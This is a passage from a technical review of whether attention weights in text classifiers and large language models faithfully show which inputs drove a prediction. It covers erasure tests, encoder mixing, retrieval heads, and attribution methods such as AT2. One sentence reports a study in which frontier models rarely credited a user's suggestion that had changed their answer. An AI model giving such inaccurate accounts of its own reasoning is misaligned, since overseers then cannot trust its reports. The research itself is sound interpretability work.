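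Where the two erasures had different results, these mostly supported attention weights as a guide to importance. In 8% to 12% of documents, erasing the top sentence changed the label and erasing the random one did not. The reverse happened in 1% to 3%. Erasing the top sentence also nearly always had the larger effect on the output probabilities, and in most exceptions the two weights were almost equal. The size of the difference in weight was less informative, since the two effects were often almost equal even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher.

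Serrano and Smith tested whole rankings by erasing items from the top down until the label changed. They compared the attention ranking with a gradient ranking, based on the derivative of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

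The gradient ranking has an advantage here because the derivative's sign lets it put the items that support the predicted label first. A large attention weight may belong to an item that counts against the label, and erasing that item makes the model more confident. So the experiment shows that attention is a poor guide to which items to erase to overturn a decision, but it is weaker evidence on whether the items with large weights matter in either direction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge this looser sense of importance among their limitations.

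They also compared encoders on the same texts, which helps to separate the two causes, because repeated evidence in the text can't account for differences between encoders. Among models that attend directly to words, those with a recurrent encoder often kept their label until a large share of the words had been erased. Models with a convolutional encoder, which lets each word's vector draw on only two neighbours to either side, changed their label much sooner. Models without an encoder changed theirs sooner still, and in those models attention ranked words about as well as the gradient did, or better. Erasing words at random also changed the label sooner in those models, so part of the difference is that their decisions were less stable. The rest of the difference is good evidence that recurrent encoders copy the signal from a few words to many positions.

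### When the vectors are nearly the same

The effect on attention follows from the weighted sum. Write each encoded vector as $h_i = m + d_i$, where $m$ is the average vector of the text and $d_i$ is what distinguishes position $i$. Because the weights sum to 1,

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i = m + \sum_i \alpha_i d_i .$$

The attention weights affect only the last term. If the encoder copies the same information to every position, the $d_i$ are small and almost any weights give the same context vector. Shuffling the weights then doesn't change the output, whether or not the text repeats its evidence.

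Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured the extent of this in recurrent classifiers. They applied the final classifier to each word's vector separately to find the probability the model would output if that word had all the attention. Averaged over all the words of correctly classified texts, this probability was 0.71 on SST and 0.89 on AG News. That average includes words like "the" and "of", so on AG News the model could have attended to nearly any word and made the same prediction. With repeated evidence but no mixing, as in the review with three damning words, "the" on its own would give a probability of only 0.5.

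Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used a more general measure called conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean vector of the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, m).$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. Their recurrent encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. But conicity treats all directions alike, while the classifier's output may depend on only one. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, yet a classifier that uses the sign of the second coordinate would give them opposite labels. This may be why conicity doesn't predict the correlations from the earlier experiments. It is 0.77 for both the newsgroup posts and the drug-reaction tweets, but Jain and Wallace's tau with gradients was about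 0.1 for the posts and 0.45 for the tweets.

### Polarity and what training rewards

Similar vectors also leave the attention layer with little to learn. Sun and Lu use their polarity scores to study attention through the gradient updates during training. A simple form of the idea is to let $p_i = \theta \cdot h_i$ be the polarity of the vector at word $i$, meaning how strongly it pushes the classifier toward one label. If $z$ is the input to the logistic function, and $e_i$ is the word's score before the softmax, the attention formulas give

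$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i} = \alpha_i \Big( p_i - \sum_j \alpha_j p_j \Big).$$

In a positive review, training therefore raises the scores of words that are more positive than the weighted average of the text and lowers the others. In a negative review, it does the reverse. The scores of neutral words tend to fall in both kinds of review, so over many reviews attention should move toward strongly positive or negative words, as people reading a heatmap hope it does.

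If mixing gives every position about the same polarity, the bracket is close to zero and training does little to favour one word over another. The final weights may then depend largely on their random starting values. Tutek and Šnajder saw something similar when their dot-product attention always became uniform until they changed how they initialised the query. They suspected that the small starting values made all the scores too similar. A weak training signal would make it harder to recover from this.

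Repeated evidence can produce a milder version of this effect. If three words have equal polarity, weighting them equally gives nearly the same output as putting a weight of 0.9 on one of them, so nothing in the formula favours equal weights. A reader can trust that the word with the large weight is evidence, but can't conclude from the weights that the other two mattered less to the decision.

Mixing can also lead a model to put large weights on punctuation. Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, although it made up only about 11% of the tokens. They suggest that the vectors summarise the surrounding text instead of describing their own words. A large weight on a full stop could then be appropriate, because its vector may hold the sentiment of the whole sentence, but a heatmap would shade only the full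 stop and not the words that conveyed the sentiment. An attention sink is different because it draws large weights while contributing little content.

### Training the encoder to keep words apart

If mixing is the cause, an encoder that mixes less should have more informative weights. Mohankumar and colleagues added conicity to the training loss to keep the model's vectors diverse. Conicity fell by between 71% and 93%, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0% on SST and from 89.5% to 88.5% on IMDB. Shuffling the weights now changed the outputs considerably. On Yelp, punctuation's share of attention dropped to 3.1%.

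They report that the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose by an average of 65%. More than half of that average comes from two datasets outside classification where the correlation started very low, a bAbI task (0.16 to 0.70) and the Quora questions (0.19 to 0.58). On the eight classification datasets, the mean correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.82. On SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

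Diverse vectors don't necessarily describe their own words. An encoder could store each word's meaning one position late and still have a low conicity. The rise in correlation makes this unlikely as a general pattern, since the gradients are for the input words. Another test also makes it unlikely. Mohankumar and colleagues extracted a small part of each text that was enough for an accurate prediction. On SST, the share of attention on these words rose from 35% to 62%, even though the extracts were shorter.

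Tutek and Šnajder's remedy works on the link between vector and word directly. Their "tying" method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the distance between a word's encoded vector and its input vector:

$$\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - x_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares ordinary and tied models with additive attention. The last two columns give the average probability from one word's vector alone.

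| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | F1 lost by shuffling, ordinary | F1 lost by shuffling, tied | One word alone, ordinary | One word alone, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 0.712 | 0.586 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 0.887 | 0.615 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 0.811 | 0.577 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 0.625 | 0.533 |
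| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 0.568 | 0.531 |

Tying lowers F1 by at most 1.2 points and makes the models depend much more on their attention weights. Adding the input vector to the encoded one worked less well. On SST and IMDB, this left the probability from one word almost unchanged (0.685 and 0.609), even though the vectors contained far more information about their own words. It isn't enough for the vector at "the" to encode that word if it also encodes "negative".

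In preliminary runs with more recurrent layers, ordinary models became even less sensitive to shuffling. On IMDB, shuffling lowered performance by 13.4 points with one layer and 1.4 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive, but they fit the idea that each layer mixes the text further.

### Task scaling, and a test with BERT

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) left the encoder unchanged and gave each vocabulary word a learned score $s_i$ that does not depend on context. The context vector becomes $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i h_i$. They tested this "task scaling" on five datasets by deleting words from the input, highest-ranked first, until the predicted label changed. They ranked words by attention weight alone, and also by that weight times the gradient of the output with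 respect to it. The table shows the average fraction of words they had to delete, so lower is better. It uses the simplest of their three variants.

| Encoder | Plain weights | Plain weights, scaled model | Weight × gradient | Weight × gradient, scaled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
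| Recurrent (GRU) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

In the unscaled models, both rankings do worst with BERT and best with the encoder that processes each word separately. This result extends Serrano and Smith's pattern to a transformer, although the weights come from an attention layer added on top of BERT, not from BERT's own heads.

Scaling helps the product of weight and gradient much more than the plain weights, because the product includes the scaling factor $s_i$ and the plain weight does not. Leaving aside the slope of the output function, the derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $s_i\,\theta \cdot h_i$, so the product is $\alpha_i s_i\,\theta \cdot h_i$, which is what position $i$ adds to the classifier's sum. A heatmap of the plain weights shows only one of the two numbers that multiply each $h_i$ in the context vector. In the recurrent models,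 deleting the single word with the largest weight changed the label slightly less often after scaling than before.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best ranking in the scaled models beat leave-one-out, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in 40 of 50 comparisons. But those methods explained the unscaled models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better explanations from that of models that are easier to explain. The same limit applies to all three remedies, which produce a new classifier with more readable weights but can't make an existing classifier's weights more readable.

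### Weights that reveal the label

Tutek and Šnajder count sensitivity to shuffling in a model's favour, because fewer alternative heatmaps then fit the same prediction. But a model can be sensitive for a bad reason, such as the "combinatorial shortcuts" described in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020). In these shortcuts, the attention weights themselves carry information that later parts of the model use, in addition to what the highlighted words contribute.

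For example, an encoder may already have mixed the sentiment of a review into every vector. The attention layer could then put most of its weight on a comma in positive reviews and on a full stop in negative ones. A classifier that can tell the two punctuation marks apart would predict the label correctly. Shuffling the weights would ruin its predictions, even though neither mark is evidence of sentiment. This resembles the earlier inference example, where the weights had to pass on the result of a comparison, except that here the classifier could get the sentiment directly from the vectors.

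Bai and colleagues consider these shortcuts one root cause of the poor match between attention and importance, and propose two methods to reduce them. Tying should also help, because an attention layer whose inputs mostly represent single words can pass on less information about the label. Sensitivity to shuffling still needs support from a word-level test, such as deletion or a planted feature.

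### Why the diabetes notes are different

The diabetes summaries were the main exception when Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights, and they were an exception again when Jain and Wallace searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. For most datasets, they often found very different weights. For patients the model identified as diabetic, they mostly found only similar ones, while for the other patients they again found very different ones. Tutek and Šnajder also found that, on this dataset, any change they made to a trained model's attention weights reduced F1 to zero, meaning the model no longer correctly identified any diabetic patients.

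If a few words reliably indicate diabetes, as Jain and Wallace suspect, the prediction should collapse when those words lose their weight. For patients without diabetes, the model probably gives the negative label because those words are missing, as with "zorp" in the planted data, so the weights can be placed almost anywhere without changing the prediction. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the anemia summaries are longer and shuffling lowered those models' F1 by 22 points, not to zero. In the anemia task, both labels name a condition, acute or chronic, and each can have its own evidence.

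This exception does not show up in Kendall's tau, which mostly reflects the order of the unimportant words. Tau is even lower for patients with diabetes than for those without.

Other predictions from hospital notes don't show the same behaviour. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) predicted readmission, death within a year, complications after hip or knee surgery, and 25 types of illness. With a recurrent encoder, tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, and in most cases they could change the weights a lot without changing the prediction. They report no exception like diabetes. A patient's risk of dying within a year probably depends on many findings scattered through the notes, so no single word has to receive much weight.

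The contrast is imperfect because about 86% of the patients in the mortality test set survived. If survival is the default label, as the absence of diabetes is, most of those predictions would be insensitive to the weights anyway. Jain and colleagues also replaced the learned weights at test time with ones based on each word's importance in a simple logistic regression. For mortality, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived) fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. This swap is a gentler test than shuffling because the new weights, though often quite different from the old ones, also favoured words associated with the outcome.

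Despite these reservations, the clinical tasks are all text classification, with the same kind of document and encoder, so the type of task can't explain why attention tracks importance well for diabetic patients and poorly elsewhere. How concentrated the evidence is, and whether the text contains any evidence for the predicted label, explain more. The drug-reaction tweets fit this account. When Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words in order of attention weight, before scaling, they had to remove 88% of a tweet on average to change its label, compared with 38% of a film review. In Jain and Wallace's version of the dataset, 88% of the test tweets mention no drug reaction, and deleting words from such a tweet doesn't add evidence of one.

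## Question answering: located evidence in transformers and large language models

In question answering, the evidence can be even more concentrated than in the diabetes summaries. If only one sentence in an article gives the year a bridge opened, a model that didn't learn the year in training has to get it from that sentence. That should be the only sentence whose deletion greatly affects the answer, so leave-one-out avoids the problem that repeated evidence causes in reviews.

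The case is stronger for transformers because only attention moves information between positions. For the year to reach the position where the model writes its answer, some head must have put weight on the year or on a position that had already received it. A recurrent encoder can also pass the year along in its hidden state, which may partly explain the low correlations that Jain and Wallace found on bAbI and the CNN questions.

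This argument shows only that at least one head attends to the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has 1,024 heads, and most of them have other functions.

### What goes wrong in the average

Suppose 20 of the 1,024 heads each put a weight of 0.9 on the sentence about the bridge, which contains the answer, and 60 others each put 0.4 on an unrelated sentence, perhaps because it starts a paragraph. If no other head gives either sentence any weight, the average across all heads is 0.018 for the bridge sentence and 0.023 for the unrelated one. The unrelated sentence ranks higher, even though the 20 heads may have supplied the whole answer.

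Attention sinks add to the problem. A head's weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, much of the weight often goes to the first token or a delimiter. A sink at the start of the prompt has little effect on a ranking of the article's sentences, because the ranking excludes the first token. But a sink on a full stop or delimiter inside the article can raise the score of the sentence that contains it.

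A large weight can also have little effect because the vector it multiplies is small. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, describe a correction that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020. Let $f(x_j)$ be the vector that a head would pass on from position $j$ if that position had all the weight. What position $i$ receives from position $j$ is then $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and its size is

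$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij} \, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert .$$

Here is a made-up case with three positions from the story about Sandra and the garden.

| Position | Weight | Vector passed on | Length of vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Sandra | 0.10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 |
| garden | 0.20 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.00 |

A full stop can have the largest attention weight and contribute the least. Kobayashi and colleagues analysed BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia and found that its separator marker and punctuation contribute little. Maiorca and colleagues also found that attention matched word influence more closely when each weight was multiplied by the length of the vector that position passes on. But length ignores direction, so two positions with equal weights that pass on (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both look important although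 they cancel out.

### Weights that cannot affect the output

Some of the weight in a row of attention may have no effect on the head's output. Suppose that three words have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 produce the sum (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third vector is the average of the other two, so moving its weight to them in equal shares leaves the sum unchanged.

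Such exchanges are always possible when a text has more tokens than the vectors have coordinates. In BERT's smaller version each head's vectors have 64 coordinates, so any longer text qualifies. Write $A$ for the matrix of attention weights and $V$ for the matrix whose rows are the vectors. Each row of $A$ then splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel} V = 0, \qquad AV = A^{\perp} V .$$

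Brunner and colleagues introduced this split in 2020 and called $A^{\perp}$ effective attention. Sun and Marasović compared it with ordinary attention in BERT on five datasets. Among the kinds of token they examined, the separator marker received one of the two highest ordinary attention weights on every dataset except QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On every dataset except SST-2, which consists of film reviews, effective attention put less weight on the separator and punctuation, and more on nouns, verbs and pronouns. The weight on the start-of-text marker hardly changed, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found that its contribution was also small.

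Sun and Marasović also sorted attention maps by their visual pattern. On MRPC, a dataset of possible paraphrases, the share with vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to delimiters, fell from 31.8% for ordinary attention to 13.0% for effective attention. On SST-2 it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. These percentages are rough because they come from an image classifier trained on 400 hand-labelled maps of ordinary attention, and effective attention can include negative numbers and numbers above 1.

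They recommend effective attention because only this part contributes to the output. But effective attention is the shortest row of weights that would give the same result, and it doesn't measure how much each word contributed. In the three-word example, it is one third for each word under both sets of weights, yet the third word supplies 80% of the sum in one case and nothing in the other. The length-weighted formula is better suited to attribution to words.

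### Mixing across layers

Both corrections apply to one layer at a time, but after the first layer each position also contains information from other tokens. In the earlier story about Sandra and the milk, a head in the first layer can copy "garden" to the position of "milk", and a head in the second can copy it from there to the answer. The second layer's weights then highlight "milk", even though the information came from "garden".

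Attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows such paths by multiplying the layers' weights together. It averages the heads of each layer and assumes that every position keeps half of its old content:

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)} \tilde{A}^{(1)} .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the content a position keeps, and $L$ is the number of layers. If the answer position puts 0.8 on "milk" in the second layer, and "milk" puts 0.7 on "garden" in the first, the path contributes 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 to the score of "garden". The second layer alone would give "garden" a score of zero.

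Rollout corrects for mixing between tokens but still has the other problems. It assumes, rather than measures, that attention and the residual connection each contribute half. It also ignores the size of the vectors and averages across heads, so 20 useful heads are still diluted by a thousand others. The attention scores that Neely and colleagues reported for DistilBERT came from rollout, so the low correlations between those scores and other measures don't show how well better-chosen heads would have correlated.

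### Finding the heads that copy the answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for useful attention heads with a test called needle in a haystack. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One such sentence recommends eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. They checked that the model couldn't answer from memory, so it had to copy from the text.

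A head gets credit for a token if two things happen while the model writes that token. The head's largest weight must fall inside the hidden sentence, and it must fall on the same token that the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense, then

$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{\lvert g_h \cap k \rvert}{\lvert k \rvert} .$$

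Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence at ten depths. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling a head a retrieval head. Models fine-tuned from the same base model had nearly the same retrieval heads (the scores correlated above 0.8), while scores from different model families correlated below 0.1. *From Interpretability to Performance*, a 2026 paper on improving retrieval heads, still starts from this definition.

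The definition only describes where weights fall, so Wu and colleagues also switched heads off by masking them. With about 50 retrieval heads masked, roughly 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test dropped below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, a model might still mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more masked, it wrote fluent but invented answers, such as a recommendation to go to the beach.

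Answers to more realistic questions depended less on these heads. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, whose facts Mistral-7B-Instruct could not have learned in training. Masking the model's retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two conditions reported. This may be because the articles repeat some facts, or because the model uses heads that extract information from a passage without copying it word for word.

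Masking shows that a head matters, but doesn't by itself show that its weights identify the words the model used. The mistakes of unmasked models are better evidence of this. When a model copied the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active and focused on that part. When it invented an answer, they mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink. The weights of these heads therefore matched what the model did even when it was wrong, as a faithful explanation requires. Comparing the weights with the correct supporting sentence would have made them look unfaithful in both cases.

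### Heads that respond to the question

Requiring an exact copy leaves out heads that find a relevant passage which the model then paraphrases or reasons about. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much weight the question puts on the passages that annotators marked as relevant. For a question $q$ and relevant passages $D^*$, the score of head $h$ is

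$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \; \sum_{d \in D^*} \; \sum_{j \in d} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} .$$

They calculated the question-based score on 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the 32 highest-scoring heads are also among the 32 strongest under the copying definition. Two random sets of 32 heads would share one on average, so the two kinds of head are related but far from identical. Masking the 32 question-based heads almost completely stopped the model from finding needles, while masking the 32 copying heads did considerably less harm. This is a strong result for the question-based score, because the needle test should have favored the copying heads.

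Zhang and colleagues then ranked passages by the weight they received from these heads alone. They used 16 heads for the smaller models and 32 for the largest. *DySCO* (2026) also gives 16 to 32 heads as the usual range, or 1–2% of all heads. To remove weight that a passage attracts regardless of the question, they subtracted the score it gets when the question is "N/A". The table compares this method with one that uses every head. It shows the percentage of relevant passages among the top 10 for LongMemEval and the top 5 for CLIPPER, where the task is to judge whether claims about a book are true.

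| Model | LongMemEval, all heads | LongMemEval, selected heads | CLIPPER, all heads | CLIPPER, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3 | 91.8 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.2 | 88.3 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

The largest model does worse on LongMemEval with all heads than BM25, a standard formula based on shared words, which scores 67.5. It does much better with selected heads, so its attention already contained the information. The heads used for CLIPPER were selected on LongMemEval, so the selection also carries over to another task.

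Still, these figures measure agreement with annotators, and Zhang and colleagues' results give a reason for caution about faithfulness. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B only the top-ranked passages, its answers improved by more than 10% over those it gave with the full text. In at least some cases, then, the selected heads ranked the right passage highly but the model failed to make good use of it when given the full text, so their weights would have been a poor explanation of its wrong answer.

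### Learning how far to trust each head

To explain an answer, it makes more sense to choose heads by whether their weights predict what happens when a source is removed. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, did this with a method called AT2. A source can be a token or a sentence. For each source $s$, let $a_{\ell h}(s)$ be the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The importance score is

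$$w_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(s),$$

with one learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head. Averaged attention is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

To learn the coefficients, they removed a random half of the sources 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples. They removed a source by blocking all attention to it, and recorded the new probability of the original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as well as possible with these probabilities. The training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but after that, scoring the sources for a new answer requires no removals.

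In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a passage about an American football game and asked for Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards and then listed his three field goals. One head in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25" in the passage, while averaged attention gave its highest score to a token that seems unrelated to the answer.

For their main test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues again removed random halves of the sources and calculated the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects. This is a fairer test of attention than Kendall's tau over words. Suppose only one source matters much, and a method identifies it but scores all the others at random. About half of the removals include that source, and the method correctly separates these from the rest. The expected Spearman correlation is then 0.75, however long the text is, whereas the expected tau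 over 100 sentences would be 0.02. The researchers also measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources.

AT2 did better on both tests than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as a method that fits a new linear model to at least 32 removals for each answer. Averaged attention was far less consistent. It predicted the effects of removals poorly in Phi-3.5-mini, and in earlier work by Cohen-Wang and others it came close to the removal-based method in some models but not in others. Because the task was the same, the difference must come from how computation is distributed among each model's attention heads.

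AT2 is both trained and evaluated on the effects of removing text, which gives it an advantage over gradients. LIME has the same advantage on the ERASER benchmark. I think it is also correct to object that a regression on attention weights explains the answer, rather than attention itself. This only slightly weakens the result, because a fixed set of coefficients can predict the effects of removals on new texts only if the weights of some heads carry that information.

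Newer methods still usually aim to estimate the effect of removing part of the input. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls suffice to approximate the leave-one-out values of all passages at once. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies per-head features to images, using 1,152 features for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It trains its predictor only on examples with correct final answers, so the predictor may be less reliable on wrong answers, where a user might need it most.

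### From answers to summaries

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested question answering on three datasets and summarisation on CNN/DailyMail news articles. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. Which heads are useful therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the task, at least among tasks where the model draws on a given text. The general instructions included summaries and questions, and the tests did not include sentiment or topic classification, where evidence is more scattered.

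A summary sentence often combines several parts of an article, so explanation methods will probably agree less about its sources. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared attention, LIME, DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP on 500 articles from each of two news datasets. The four methods disagreed substantially about which sentences mattered. They disagreed less when each article was divided into groups of related sentences and each group's summary was explained separately. Part of this improvement could be due to chance, because methods are more likely to pick the same sentences when there are fewer to choose from.

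*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses attention to trace summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations back to the source text. Its reference answers come from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which lists the source sentences that support each part of the summary. These answers are a sensible standard for a doctor who wants to check a claim but, like supporting facts marked by people, they aren't evidence of what influenced the summarizing model.

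### Facts the model already knows

Needle tests avoid a problem common in practice, which is that a language model may be able to answer without the passage. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with or without a passage naming Paris. The match between the answer and the passage doesn't show whether the passage caused the answer.

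Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the passage shows whether the model follows it. Yu and colleagues made such changes for 113 questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer from memory. The model adopted the false answer in 63.7% of cases and kept its own in 31.0%. When they shuffled the words of the false passage, adoption fell to 31.9%, so it depended on more than the false answer appearing in the text. On another dataset the model followed the passage 94.2% of the time. But as Yu and colleagues point out, following a changed passage doesn't prove that the original passage caused the original answer.

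When a model has already learned a fact, an attention head may put as much weight on "Paris" as it would on an unfamiliar name, while leave-one-out gives the passage a score near zero because the model can answer without it. The two measures can disagree in this way without either being wrong.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods that rank passages by changing or removing them. They applied the methods to each model and to a copy they had trained further so that its weights also contained some of the facts in the passages. For Llama 3 8B, rank-biased overlap between the two versions' rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

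Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the training. They are right if the score is meant to identify passages worth citing. But if it is meant to predict the effect of removing a passage, it should fall once the model knows the fact. A user can't tell from a low score whether the passage is irrelevant or repeats what the model already knows.

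Asking a model what influenced its answer doesn't help much either. When Zhou and colleagues tested the self-reports of eleven frontier models, nine of the models credited a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

### Questions that need several steps

If a question needs two passages, removing either one ruins the answer, and removing the other as well changes nothing. AT2 and similar methods add up the passages' scores, so they predict twice as much damage from removing both as from removing one. Suppose only these two passages matter and each random removal deletes either with probability one half. Even a method that gives both passages equal scores and all the others zero then reaches a Spearman correlation of only about 0.82. The maximum is the same if either passage alone would be enough.

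Attention scores can still help models answer multi-step questions. On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two passages mixed in with several distractors, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and let the model answer again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by 32 removals.

Today's models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which moves the evidence for the answer from the passage to those steps. Suppose a passage says that Sandra has 3 apples and John has 5, and the model writes "together they have 8" before its final answer, "8". The model only has to copy "8" from its own text, so an accurate heatmap for the final token would shade the reasoning and leave the passage almost blank.

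Leave-one-out has the same gap if the reasoning stays fixed. Deleting John's apples from the passage hardly changes the probability of "8" when the reasoning still contains "together they have 8". If the model reasons again from the shortened passage, the answer will probably change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues held the reasoning fixed when they applied AT2 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. AT2 again did better than averaged attention and gradients, but this setup measures only direct influence on the answer.

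Experiments with masked heads show that the passage or question matters before the final answer, while the model is reasoning. When Wu and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer immediately on three benchmarks, masking retrieval heads made little difference, presumably because the model mostly used what it had memorised. When it reasoned step by step, the same masking badly hurt its performance, and it overlooked information in the question and made things up.

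### Tracing influence through generated text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence back through the reasoning. They first use any importance measure to score how much each generated token or sentence draws on everything before it. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that each generated item's scores sum to 1. These shares form a matrix $A$, and the total influence along all paths is

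$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1} .$$

The series is finite because influence only runs forward in the text. In the apple example, suppose that "together they have 8" gets half its influence from Sandra's number and half from John's, and that the answer gets 0.9 of its influence from this sentence and 0.1 directly from John's number. Sandra's number has no direct influence on the answer, but its total influence through the graph is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. John's total is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The calculation resembles attention rollout, but it traces influence through the generated text instead of through the layers.

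Walker and Ewetz tested several importance measures with and without the graph. They deleted the prompt's sentences in order of importance and plotted the probability of the original output as it fell. The table shows the area under that curve for MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, where a smaller area is better.

| Importance measure | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, graph | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, graph |
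|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Replacing sentences | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

The graph improved every measure here, as it did in all of Walker and Ewetz's other deletion tests. Multiplying by attention made little difference, and it made the results slightly worse when the graph was used. But Walker and Ewetz summed attention over all layers and heads, the same kind of average that worked badly in Phi-3.5-mini. Selected or learned heads might do better in the graph.

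They also inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems, so they knew which sentences of the prompt mattered. They then measured the share of relevant sentences whose importance was within 50% of an equal split. For attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, using the graph raised this share from 0.52 to 0.62 in Llama 3 3B, but the share barely changed in the 8B model (0.148 to 0.153) and fell slightly in Qwen 3 8B (0.406 to 0.399). The measure favors even splits, although a model might legitimately depend more on one number than another.

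Any errors in the measure used to calculate the graph's shares also carry over into the graph, and setting negative scores to zero hides anything that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

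## Translation: attention compared with word alignment

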